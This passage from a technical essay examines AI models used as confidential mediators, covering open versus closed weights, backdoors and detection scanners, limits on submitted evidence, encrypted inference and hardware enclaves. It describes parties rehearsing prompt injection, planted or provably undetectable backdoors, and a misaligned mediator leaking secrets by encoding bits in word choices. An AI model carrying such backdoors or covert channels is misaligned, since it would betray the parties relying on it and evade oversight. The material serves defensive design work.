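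Rinberg claims that this loop can resolve basically any dispute, which seems too strong, since the supplier may have agreed the new delivery date in a phone call that nobody recorded. Appeals also don't help when the model overlooks a violation, because the auditor never sees the data that would prove the model wrong. An arbitration needs a procedure for both sides, since a ruling that wrongly clears the supplier harms the customer just as much. The ledger's summaries are also outputs that need limits, because a model writes them after reading confidential files.

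The ledger has a more serious gap if the model is open. A party with its own copy can try a thousand edits privately and file only the one that works, so the ledger would show a single successful appeal.

### Open or closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If they are public, both firms can download them, test them and confirm that the enclave is using the same ones. Shumailov and colleagues say that, in practice, running a TCME in an enclave restricts the parties to open models and open-source software, because full attestation is otherwise impractical or impossible. But they warn that an open model lets an adversary prepare misleading inputs offline.

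The signed plan makes such a rehearsal easier because it contains the exact prompt. The supplier can run the agreed model on its own machines, guess what the customer will submit, and see which evidence produces "no breach". It might hide commands in the evidence, but it may not need to. If it has 3,000 genuine emails and is allowed to submit 200, it can try thousands of selections and send the most favourable one. Every email would be authentic, and a filter for prompt injection would find nothing.

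One of Rinberg's two defences is for the plan to authorise several models and let the enclave pick one at random, so that a planted command has to work on all of them. This makes the attack harder, although someone with copies of every model can test a command against all of them together. In a close case, the random choice of model may also decide who wins.

Rinberg's other defence lets each side put a secret filter in front of the model. The supplier cannot practise getting past a filter it has never seen, and it may not try if the consequences of getting caught are bad enough. But the customer's filter would then read the supplier's emails, so Rinberg would give it read-only access and let it return very little information. The customer could still write a filter that rejects any email helpful to the supplier, and the supplier would have to appeal.

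Closed weights make rehearsal much harder. If the provider sells access to the same model, a party can still practise on it, but more slowly and through an account that the provider can monitor. But at least one side has to accept a model it cannot examine. Suppose a regulator supplies a closed model to inspect a company, and the only permitted answers are "violation" and "no violation". The model could still leak a secret by falsely answering "violation" whenever it finds that the company uses a certain technique. The company would win its appeal, but the regulator would already have learned that it uses the technique.

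Enclaves can help the company to some extent. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run a safety benchmark inside an enclave. This lets a model's owner and an auditor who distrust each other keep their material secret and still get a result that others can verify. Their prototype uses Llama 3.1. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that lets an outside evaluator study a closed model's internal computations without seeing its weights. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model could inspect private code or a private model for things the user is worried about, though they call the result a soft guarantee.

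Whether an open-weight or a closed model is better depends mostly on what the parties may submit. If the inputs are a few numbers, a party gains little by rehearsing them against the model, so the parties may as well use one whose weights they can inspect. A closed model from a supplier with no stake in the case may be safer when a hostile party can submit hundreds of pages, provided that both sides can have the model tested.

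### Why inspection cannot rule out a backdoor

Testing and inspection work best on accidental faults. A model with a backdoor, which is a deliberate fault, behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker wants.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's tests. The company then secretly sells customers a service that changes a few digits in their loan application, perhaps the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves it.

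They prove that anyone can add such a backdoor to any model using a digital signature scheme. Roughly, the altered model checks whether the small details of an input form a valid signature on the rest of it. If they do, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so even a bank that obtained some doctored applications could not make another. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ, so further testing will not reveal the backdoor.

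If the parties have the weights, they can look for the part of the model that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for certain simple models, inspecting the weights also fails to reveal a backdoor. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

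That proof does not cover the large language models a mediator would use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to many-layered networks, with backdoors that even a detector with unlimited computing power could spot only slightly better than by guessing. But their method requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, and developers do not build language models that way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier extension to language models as far from practical. Nobody has shown a practical way to put a provably undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model's weights. However, the parties would need a method for showing that a model has no backdoor,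 and no such method exists yet.

Recent detection methods find many backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or its effect. Models with backdoors often repeat the examples that taught them the trigger, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and samples its replies under 510 settings. It collects phrases that recur, then tests which of them make the model's output less varied and disturb its attention, the mechanism by which it relates words to one another. An approximate trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour.

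The scanner assumes that the attacker trained the model on examples containing a trigger phrase. A backdoor in a mediator might instead respond to a subject, such as any dispute involving a particular company. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor tied to Harry Potter and found that only one of 512 unprompted samples had anything to do with it. This tested the scanner's premise, not the full method, which starts from the user marker, but it suggests that a broad subject may leave fewer traces than a fixed phrase.

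Attackers can also adapt. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew which part of the weights it examines.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theoretical result about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model can learn the trigger from those examples, so can a defender who has as many of them and repeats the training. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn. The result doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which the two firms wouldn't have before something went wrong, so the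 result would be more useful for an investigation afterwards.

Hidden loyalties without a precise trigger are also hard to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and had an AI investigator question them. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best tool. Most of that improvement disappeared on models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better, but the investigator was told that there was something to find and could make ten guesses.

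The parties can lower the risk of a backdoor without being able to detect one. A model published before the dispute cannot contain a trigger made for these two firms, although its developer, like the loan company, could have built in a general one and sold access to it later. Goldwasser and colleagues consider adding random noise to inputs, which destroys a trigger hidden in small changes to the input if the defender knows how large those changes can be. A crude equivalent for a mediator would be to round every figure to the nearest thousand. Training the model further is less reliable, because the same researchers show that signature-based backdoors can survive it.

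### Limiting what each side may submit

Tightly restricting inputs helps protect against backdoors as well as planted commands. In the house sale, each party's limit is one of 1,024 numbers, so there are 1,048,576 possible pairs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the parties can test every pair before they start and confirm that none triggers a backdoor. They could not test every possible email this way. The numbers are also too small to hold a common type of digital signature that could act as a trigger, since the signature takes 512 bits and each number has only ten.

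Shumailov and colleagues suggest writing the limits as formal patterns and enforcing them with a separate program in its own enclave. For the customer's production records, the pattern is a date, a time and a whole number up to 10,000. The program rejects everything else before it reaches the model, so the customer has nowhere to write an instruction. The firms should turn as much of the evidence as they can into fields like these.

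The program can restrict the supplier's emails to a maximum length, a range of dates and a set of permitted characters. Converting them to plain text removes white lettering, hidden comments and other places to hide a command. A length limit leaves less room for a rehearsed attack, but it may also exclude a long technical email containing the sentence that settles the case. If the number of emails is limited, the choice of which ones to include matters more, so the plan might require every email about the order or let the enclave choose them at random.

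No format check can separate evidence from instructions when both are ordinary sentences. A supplier might honestly write "Please disregard my last message about the delay" to a customer, but attackers use the same kind of text to redirect a model. A program that deleted every such sentence would destroy evidence. The firms can label the emails as evidence in the prompt and tell the model not to obey them, but the model must then reliably distinguish evidence from instructions, and the supplier can practise attacks on it.

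### True answers to false data

Yao pointed out that no protocol can stop a party from lying about its input. The same is true of a TCME, because correctness requires only that y be the right output for whatever the parties submit.

One remedy is to accept only records that an outsider can vouch for. Duddu and He mention πCreds, a system that runs a language model in an enclave over authenticated documents and issues a certificate about what they mean. Instead of typing in a date, the supplier could submit a delivery record digitally signed by the shipping company. The shipping company could still be wrong or dishonest, but it has less reason to lie than the supplier.

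Another approach is to make the parties commit to a fixed version of their records before they know what will matter. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this could be used to check how an organisation uses its AI chips. The organisation regularly hands over a signed hash of its records. The hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the records but would no longer match if anyone changed them. The verifier can later demand a random sample of the original records, which go into a secure environment for evaluation.

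If the customer had done this with its production records, it could not have rewritten April's figures in June. It could still have entered false figures in April, so someone has to compare a random sample of the records with another source, such as electricity readings. If 50 out of 1,000 hourly records are false, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them more than 95% of the time. But if the customer needs only one false record to win the case, a sample of that size will include it only 6% of the time.

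Records can also mislead by omission. Rinberg distinguishes a positive commitment, proof that the agreed process ran, from a negative commitment, proof that nothing else is going on. An AI lab could run an honest audit on one set of computers and do the forbidden training on another. Rinberg proposes that a human auditor with wide access to the lab choose the questions, set up the automatic checks and return periodically to see that they are still connected to the real systems. The enclave could instead query those systems directly, which would give the lab less opportunity to edit the data but would also give the mediator access to far more than anyone had chosen to submit.

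None of these remedies works for a fact that exists only in someone's mind. A bank can confirm that the buyer in the house sale has 600, and a surveyor can confirm that the roof leaks, but nobody can certify the lowest price the seller would accept.

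## Running the model on encrypted or secret-shared inputs

To rule on the late delivery, an AI arbitrator has to combine the supplier's emails with the customer's production records, but the machines it runs on don't need readable copies of either. A language model is a long calculation, and its operators can carry out each step on numbers they cannot read. The inputs can be secret shares, as in the siblings' sum, or ciphertexts.

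### The calculation inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. Llama-3-8B is an open model with 8 billion weights, released by Meta in 2024. It uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token and passes each list through 32 similar layers.

Most of the work in a layer is linear, which means multiplying numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results. The rest is nonlinear. Softmax uses exponentials and a division to turn relevance scores for earlier tokens into proportions that add up to 1. An activation function applies a curved function to each number, and normalisation divides by a square root. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

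When a model runs without cryptography, linear operations take most of the time. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a review of 62 systems, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain that cryptography reverses this. The nonlinear steps use most of the resources, while multiplying by a known weight uses few.

### Computing on shares

Suppose one server holds 700 and another holds 574, which add up to 250 modulo 1,024, and the model has to multiply 250 by a weight of 3. Each server multiplies its own share by 3, which gives 52 and 698 modulo 1,024, and these add up to 750. If the weights are public, the servers can compute a whole linear layer this way without exchanging any messages.

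Attention also multiplies secret numbers together. For this the servers need three random numbers a, b and c, with c = ab, which someone has split between them in advance. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − a and y − b, which look random. Each can then work out its share of the product from

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

Exponentials and activation functions take more work. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) cuts each curve into intervals and approximates it with a simple polynomial in each one. The servers must find the right polynomial without learning which interval the input x is in. A dealer prepares a random mask r and a key for each server. The servers reveal x + r, from which they can learn nothing about x, and each uses its key to get a share of that polynomial's coefficients. Each mask and key works only once, so a single run of the model uses a very large number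 of them.

### Computing on ciphertexts

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a single server can do the whole calculation on encrypted data. Most recent systems for language models use the CKKS scheme, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once.

CKKS can only add and multiply, so the designer has to replace every exponential, division and square root with a polynomial accurate over some range. A wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial, and language models occasionally produce numbers far larger than the rest. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from weights transformed to spread these outliers across many numbers.

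The server can also do only a fixed number of multiplications in a row on a ciphertext before it has to refresh it, a step called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which a refreshed ciphertext allows 13 multiplications in a row. One refresh takes 368 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, or about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. High-degree polynomials use up the 13 multiplications quickly, so the nonlinear steps also cause much of the refreshing.

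Some designers mix methods to reduce this overhead. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sends awkward operations such as division to a second encryption scheme, which looks up the answer in an encrypted table. It generates text 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as Cachemir, an earlier system that uses CKKS alone. *ENSI* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, so the linear layers need no multiplication, and replaces softmax with a simpler function.

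The parties should treat an approximated model as a different model, although the difference can be tiny. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version of Llama-3-8B scored 71.57% on a test of recognising paraphrases, against 71.32% for the original, and predicted ordinary text equally well. But *ROSETTA* tested an older mixed system that more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The signed plan should therefore name the approximated version, and the parties should run their mock disputes on it.

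Approximation may also help a party manipulate the result. Fan and colleagues set their ranges using samples of ordinary text and add safety margins, but some inputs may still fall outside them. A polynomial can be wildly wrong outside its range. A supplier with its own copy of the model could search for an email that pushes some number out of range and spoils a ruling that would have gone against it.

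### Whom the parties have to trust

The arrangements differ most in who would have to cooperate to read the parties' files.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who could read the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a dealer | Two companies, using random numbers from a third | The two servers together, or the dealer with either server |
| Two parties, no helpers | The supplier and the customer, with one server each | Neither, unless the other hands over its shares |
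| Three servers | Three companies | Usually any two of them together |
| FHE | One company | Whoever holds the decryption key and can get the ciphertexts |

Two colluding servers could add their shares to recover every email and production record, not just the ruling. They could do this months later if both had kept their files, and neither firm would notice. A hacker or a court order that reached both servers could expose the same files. The dealer knows every mask r, and both servers see x + r, so either server could help the dealer unmask the files.

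The simplest way to find two servers that won't collude is for the supplier and the customer to run one each. If they pool their shares, they only reveal their files to each other, which they could do anyway. They still need a dealer whom both trust, or a slower protocol that works without one.

This solution has a serious weakness if the protocol, like the basic garbled circuit, is secure only against semi-honest servers, meaning those that follow every step. Protocols with malicious security also protect against servers that break the rules. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest servers, 4 allow for malicious ones, and 3 are unclear.

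A firm in a dispute has an obvious reason to break the protocol's rules. Suppose the model's ruling is 0 for "no breach" and 1 for "breach", and the servers hold a ruling of 0 as shares of 700 and 324, which add to 0 modulo 1024. The customer's server can add 1 to its share and turn "no breach" into "breach" without reading the supplier's emails. Protocols with malicious security can detect this tampering, but they need considerably more computation and communication. Ma and colleagues mention SHARK, a protocol of this kind for neural networks that uses the same type of keys as theirs.

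A dishonest FHE server can cheat without reading the encrypted data. It could run a cheaper model, or add an instruction to favour the supplier, and still return a valid ciphertext. Fan and colleagues assume the server doesn't cheat this way. To rule it out in practice, the parties would need proof that the agreed model produced the output.

Das and colleagues point out that these systems can leak the length of the input and the number of tokens generated, so even an honest server's operator may be able to tell that the supplier's emails come to 40,000 tokens. The firms can pad every input and output to a fixed length to hide this, but every case then takes as long as the longest one allowed.

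In 49 of the 62 systems, the model's weights stay secret along with the inputs, so a provider could offer a closed model for a dispute without publishing it. But *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, notes that customers cannot add cryptographic inference on their own, because the provider has to run the protocol.

### Who decrypts the ruling

With secret sharing, the servers send their shares of the ruling to both firms, which add them up to recover the ruling. With FHE, someone must hold the decryption key. Fan and colleagues, like Kanpak and Unat, assume a single client who encrypts a prompt and decrypts the answer, but a mediation has at least two parties with secrets. If only the supplier held the key, a dishonest operator could send it the customer's encrypted records, and the supplier could decrypt them all.

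One remedy is threshold encryption, in which each party holds part of the key and decryption takes every part. The firms would then have to check that they were decrypting the ruling, because an operator colluding with the supplier could label the customer's encrypted records "ruling" and ask the customer to help decrypt them. The firms should also keep the raw decrypted numbers from the operator. Kanpak and Unat note that a server that obtains such numbers from an approximate scheme like CKKS may be able to recover the secret key.

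In Cachemir and similar systems, a mediator that writes sentences needs the client to choose every token, because the server cannot feed its own choice back into the encrypted calculation. The client decrypts the scores for the whole vocabulary, chooses the next token, encrypts it and sends it back. Kanpak and Unat calculate that writing 16 tokens this way with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, would keep the client online for 4.72 hours.

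For someone using a private chatbot, this is only inconvenient. In a mediation, it would let the party that decrypts the scores extract the other side's secrets. The scores reveal more about the files than the chosen word does, and whoever chooses the tokens can insert their own text into the mediator's output. The supplier could start the ruling with "The production line had already stopped because" and read the most likely continuations.

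Kanpak and Unat's own system avoids this by choosing each token under encryption, so nobody decrypts anything until the end. This choice adds little time, since leaving it to the client would save only 2.2% of the server's time. But the rest of the calculation is slow. On one H100, GPT-2 small takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds for each token.

### How long a proposal would take

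In 2023, a three-server system called PUMA became the first to run a model with 7 billion weights, taking about five minutes per token. FHE systems can now run models of that size too. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that splits the encrypted calculation across several processors. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves time by encrypting only the last 128 tokens of the input and leaving the rest public.

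| System | Model | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (THEMIS) | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues (TurboFHE) | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues (TurboFHE) | Llama-3-8B | Read 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues (Cachemir) | Llama-3-8B | Write one token | One A100 | 97 seconds |
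| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Write one token | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 seconds |

Cachemir's reported time is an estimate, the sum of measurements of separate parts. Refreshing ciphertexts takes more than half of that time.

At 33 seconds per token, a 500-token proposal (roughly 375 words) would take about 4 hours and 35 minutes, and only about a hundred words of the input could be confidential. At Cachemir's speed, the same proposal would take more than 13 hours. It would take far longer if the server also had to choose every token under encryption. Kanpak and Unat's formula gives 0.44 hours of refreshing per token for Llama-3-8B with a very short text, so 500 tokens would take more than nine days.

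Secret sharing looks faster when preparation is excluded. SIGMA, a 2024 system with two servers and a dealer, takes 23 to 38 seconds per token for models with 7 to 13 billion weights, according to Das and colleagues. That excludes the 255 to 419 gigabytes of single-use keys needed for each token. At the lower figures, 500 tokens would take a little over three hours of computing and about 128 terabytes of keys. Delivering those keys would take another 30 hours over the 9.4-gigabit connection Das and colleagues assume. FuseFSS is 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA on the smaller models Ma and colleagues tested, and its keys are 20% to 24% smaller, so delivery would probably still be the bottleneck.

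A mediator that returns a single word avoids most of the writing time, but it still has to read the evidence. The plan for the late delivery allows the supplier 200 emails of 5,000 characters each, which is 250,000 tokens at about four characters per token. Even if the running time grew only in proportion to the length, TurboFHE would need about 14 hours on eight H100s, and attention makes the time grow faster. Llama-3-8B can also read only about 8,000 tokens at once. The firms would have to cut their evidence down to a few pages and accept the judgement of a small model from 2024.

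### Frontier-size models and unreliable comparisons

Nobody has shown fully encrypted or secret-shared inference on a model anywhere near the size of the best current ones. Das and colleagues found that the largest conventional model in their sample has stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. They set aside two bigger results, one with a 16.4-billion-weight model that uses only about 2.8 billion weights for each token, and one with a 70-billion-weight model that is only partially encrypted.

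They also projected the running time of larger models from published measurements. The estimates for one token range from about two minutes, without the preparation, to four hours for a model with 70 billion weights, and from about six minutes to 23 hours for one with 405 billion. For the 70-billion-weight model, that is three to five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. Memory is another obstacle. *Cerium* (2025), which describes a framework for encrypted inference on several processors, treats even Llama-3-8B as a terabyte-scale job, although the model's ordinary weights fit in about 16 gigabytes.

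Buyers should be careful when comparing these systems' published results. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their review and found only one pair with directly comparable results, in which one team had rebuilt the other's system. The most common obstacle to comparison was a difference in who has to be trusted, which affected 1,422 pairs. Cryptographic progress contributed to the headline result in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside another change, such as a lighter model, better hardware or a narrower definition of cost.

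THEMIS and TurboFHE both ran Llama-3-8B on 128 private tokens with an H100, but You and colleagues used a different method for the encrypted calculation, which they rebuilt from another team's paper because that team's code was not public. The nearly fourfold difference therefore doesn't show how much their compiler contributed. A firm choosing between the two would need to run both on its own documents.

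### Hiding data from the operator but not from the model

Even if these methods ran at full speed on the best model available and every server followed the protocol, the model's answer would still depend on everything the parties submitted, although the operator would see only random-looking numbers. Encrypted inference is meant to give the same answer as ordinary inference, so it also preserves the model's faults. If the ordinary model would set the house price at 590 because it is biased towards sellers, the encrypted one would too.

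A misaligned model could also disclose secrets through its answer. In a 500-token proposal, it could encode the buyer's ten-bit limit by choosing between "but" for 0 and "however" for 1 in ten places. A seller who knew the code could decrypt the proposal, as she is meant to, and read the buyer's limit without breaking the encryption.

This matters less in the setting most research assumes, where one person encrypts a private prompt and decrypts the answer, so any secrets in the answer are their own. A mediator's answer, however, goes to people who are not supposed to know everything that went into it. Encryption hides the buyer's limit from the operator, but the seller is the one most likely to use that limit against him.

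Encryption restricts a misaligned model in some ways. The server handles the output as ciphertext, so the model cannot email the buyer's bank or send the files to an outsider who lacks the key. If the parties use fresh keys for every sale, anything left over from one sale is useless in the next. But hidden text in a surveyor's report still reaches the model, and a written proposal can still persuade the buyer to raise his limit.

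Encryption also makes misbehaviour harder to catch. An operator that sees only ciphertext cannot log the model's reasoning, scan the documents for planted instructions or stop a run that goes wrong, as an honest operator of an ordinary system can. The parties would have to run those checks under encryption too, which takes extra computation, or rely on examining the output. Encrypted inference therefore suits parties who distrust the operator more than the model, while those who distrust the model more may be safer with a system that someone can monitor.

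## Running the model in a hardware enclave

An enclave lets the mediator read the parties' files as plain text while preventing the operator from reading them. The processor sets aside part of its memory, encrypts what it stores there and blocks access even from the machine's own operating system. The model works on unencrypted data, so it runs at nearly its normal speed. But the parties have to trust the company that designed the processor and be confident that nobody has tampered with the machine.

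Current server enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Large language models also need a graphics processor (GPU), and Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have their own confidential mode.

### One session, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for serving a model this way. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a prototype and timed it. If the two firms in the late-delivery dispute used a similar system, a session would go roughly like this:

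1. The host starts the enclave. As each piece of software loads, the hardware records its hash. These records are called measurements, and they cover the firmware, the operating system and the mediator program.
2. Each firm sends a fresh random number and asks for an attestation. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurements, its firmware version and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The GPU signs a report showing that it is a genuine Nvidia chip in confidential mode.
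3. Each firm checks the signatures against the chipmakers' certificates. It compares the measurements with those of the program in the signed plan, which it has built for itself from the published code. It rejects any enclave in debug mode, which would let the host watch it, and any old version with a known flaw.
4. The firms compare the public keys they received, to confirm that they have reached the same instance. Each uses the key to agree on a secret with the enclave, and encrypts its files with that secret.
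5. The host passes the encrypted files through the enclave's only channel to the outside. The enclave decrypts them, then encrypts the data again to send it to the GPU, which decrypts it in its own protected memory and runs the model.
6. The enclave encrypts the ruling for each firm and sends it back through the same channel.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative to step 4 that uses a key server. The server releases the decryption key to any enclave with the right attestation, so the firms could send their files before the enclave exists. But whoever can edit the server's rules can release the key to a different program, so the supplier should not leave the key to its emails on a server that the customer or the host controls.

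A firm also has to be sure that the enclave it checked is the machine that receives its files. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. To address a related weakness, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) attests the key in use for the current connection and withholds the client's sensitive data until the check succeeds.

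### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation shows only that a processor with a key certified by its maker started a program with a particular hash, and that the program holds the private key matching a particular public key. The attestation is unreliable if someone has stolen the processor's signing key or found a way to falsify the measurements.

| What the firms want to know | What the attestation shows |
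|---|---|
| Is the agreed program running? | Yes, if the hardware is sound and the firms know which program the hash belongs to |
| Is it using the agreed model? | Only if the measurements cover the weights, or the program checks them |
| Does the program have security flaws? | Nothing |
| Is the model honest, impartial and hard to fool? | Nothing |
| Are the emails and production records true? | Nothing |
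| Who can physically reach the machine? | Nothing, without a separate certificate from whoever manages it |

The fourth row matters most for a mediator. If the agreed model favours suppliers, the attestation will correctly show that this model is running. The attestation will be just as valid if the model has a backdoor or obeys hidden text in a surveyor's report. An enclave therefore protects against the operator reading the data or substituting the model, and its single channel makes unsanctioned actions harder. Disclosure, biased choice, persuasion and manipulation by a party remain possible. Carry-over depends on what the program deletes after a run and whether the operator can restart it from an old snapshot.

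An enclave has one advantage over encrypted inference in guarding against a misbehaving model. Programs inside the enclave can read the text, so the signed plan can include one that scans the documents for planted commands or inspects the model's reasoning. That program can raise an alarm without showing the operator anything else.

Published and attested code can still have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests too demanding for a phone. The flaw, in the software that prepares a server for use, let an attacker write files with full administrative rights and redirect the server's activity logs to his own machine. One check that could have prevented this appeared in Apple's published source code as an empty function. The researcher found the flaw using tools that Apple provides for outside inspection, and received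 $150,000 for reporting it. The case is a good argument for publishing the code, but it also suggests that two firms could approve a program without noticing its flaws.

### How much speed the parties lose

Biderman and colleagues ran models with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 with an AMD processor, with and without the enclave's protection. Attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each session. After that, most of the delay came from encrypting and decrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU. A larger model does more computation for each transfer, so the protection slows it down proportionally less.

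With 4 to 16 requests at once, the slowdown was about 28.5% for the smallest model and 4.6% for the middle one. Averaged over batches of 1 to 128 requests, the overhead in requests handled per second was 22% for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest. Batches of 32 or more had much higher overheads, but a mediator handling one dispute has little need for batches that large. For the largest model with an input of about 8,000 tokens, the added delay was under 1%.

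Suppose an unprotected model of that size takes 20 seconds to write a 500-token proposal. The enclave would add about a fifth of a second, plus up to six seconds for the attestation. Under encryption, the same proposal would take hours. The enclave also lets the firms use a model that can read all 200 emails.

These figures come from an unaudited research prototype. It ran on Microsoft's cloud with closed-source virtual machine code, so its users still had to trust Microsoft. It also used a single GPU. The largest models are spread over many, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the security of the connections between GPUs. NVIDIA has announced that Apple's service now uses its newer Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. This suggests larger deployments are practical, although the H100 figures may not apply to them.

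### Code and weights that the parties cannot inspect

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which program it identifies. If the source code is open, each firm can compile it and compare the result with the program in the enclave. This requires a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Where this is impossible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the parties use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or rely on a third party who has checked it. The parties should not let one side build the program unchecked, because that side could add a function that copies the files.

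Closed weights are harder to handle than open ones. In the reference design, the enclave contains a public, general-purpose loader with no secrets. The model's owner encrypts the weights, and its key server releases the key after the enclave proves that it is running the approved loader. The host and the firms never see the weights. But the attestation covers only the loader, which could run a different model just as easily.

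The loader can tie the session to one model by hashing the weights and stopping unless the result matches the hash in the signed plan. The firms would then know that the model ruling on their dispute in June is the one an independent tester examined in March. They could not learn from the hash how the owner trained the model or whether it has a backdoor. Attestation therefore can't replace testing, but it makes earlier tests more useful because the operator can't swap the model afterwards.

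The loader must also treat the model file purely as data. In the reference design, the model's architecture (the order and layout of its calculations) is secret too and arrives with the weights. If the file format allows executable code, the owner could include instructions that neither firm has approved, and the attestation would still be valid.

If the owner runs the key server, it can also withhold the key to block a case it doesn't want decided. The firms can reduce this risk by loading the model before they reveal what the dispute is about. They still have to trust the chipmakers' firmware, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge in their design.

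### Services already in use

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers with its own chips. Before a device sends any data, it checks the server's attestation against a public log of the software that Apple has released. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026).

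Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the protections the company adds to enclaves on Google machines. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. A separate virtual machine, isolated from outside inputs, holds the attested keys. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer of 2026 and to publish all the compiled programs for inspection.

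Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes AMD enclaves for the ordinary processors and a hardened platform for the TPUs. Google publishes hashes of its server programs, but its own systems check most of the attestations. At launch, Google planned to let outside experts inspect that evidence but had not yet done so.

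Google paid the security firm NCC Group to review the service. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, which did not cover the AMD platform. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the service gives strong protection against rogue employees. But a central Google system decides which servers count as genuine, so Google as an organisation could authorise a modified server that copies user data. They consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever designs the chips could always add a hidden way to extract the data.

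That compromise is reasonable for someone asking an assistant to summarise their messages, but not for a dispute in which Google is a party. Apple's arrangement has a similar limit, since Apple devices accept any software Apple has signed. Two firms in a dispute would need devices that accept only the program they have both approved, even if the provider later releases a new one.

Both companies also try to prevent attackers from singling out one user. Google sends requests through relays run by other companies, which hide where the requests came from. When NCC Group found that timing might still identify a user, Google replied that the traffic from so many users made this difficult. A mediator for a large dispute doesn't have that much traffic, and a host that has set aside one server for a hearing knows which machine to attack.

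### Attacks on the hardware

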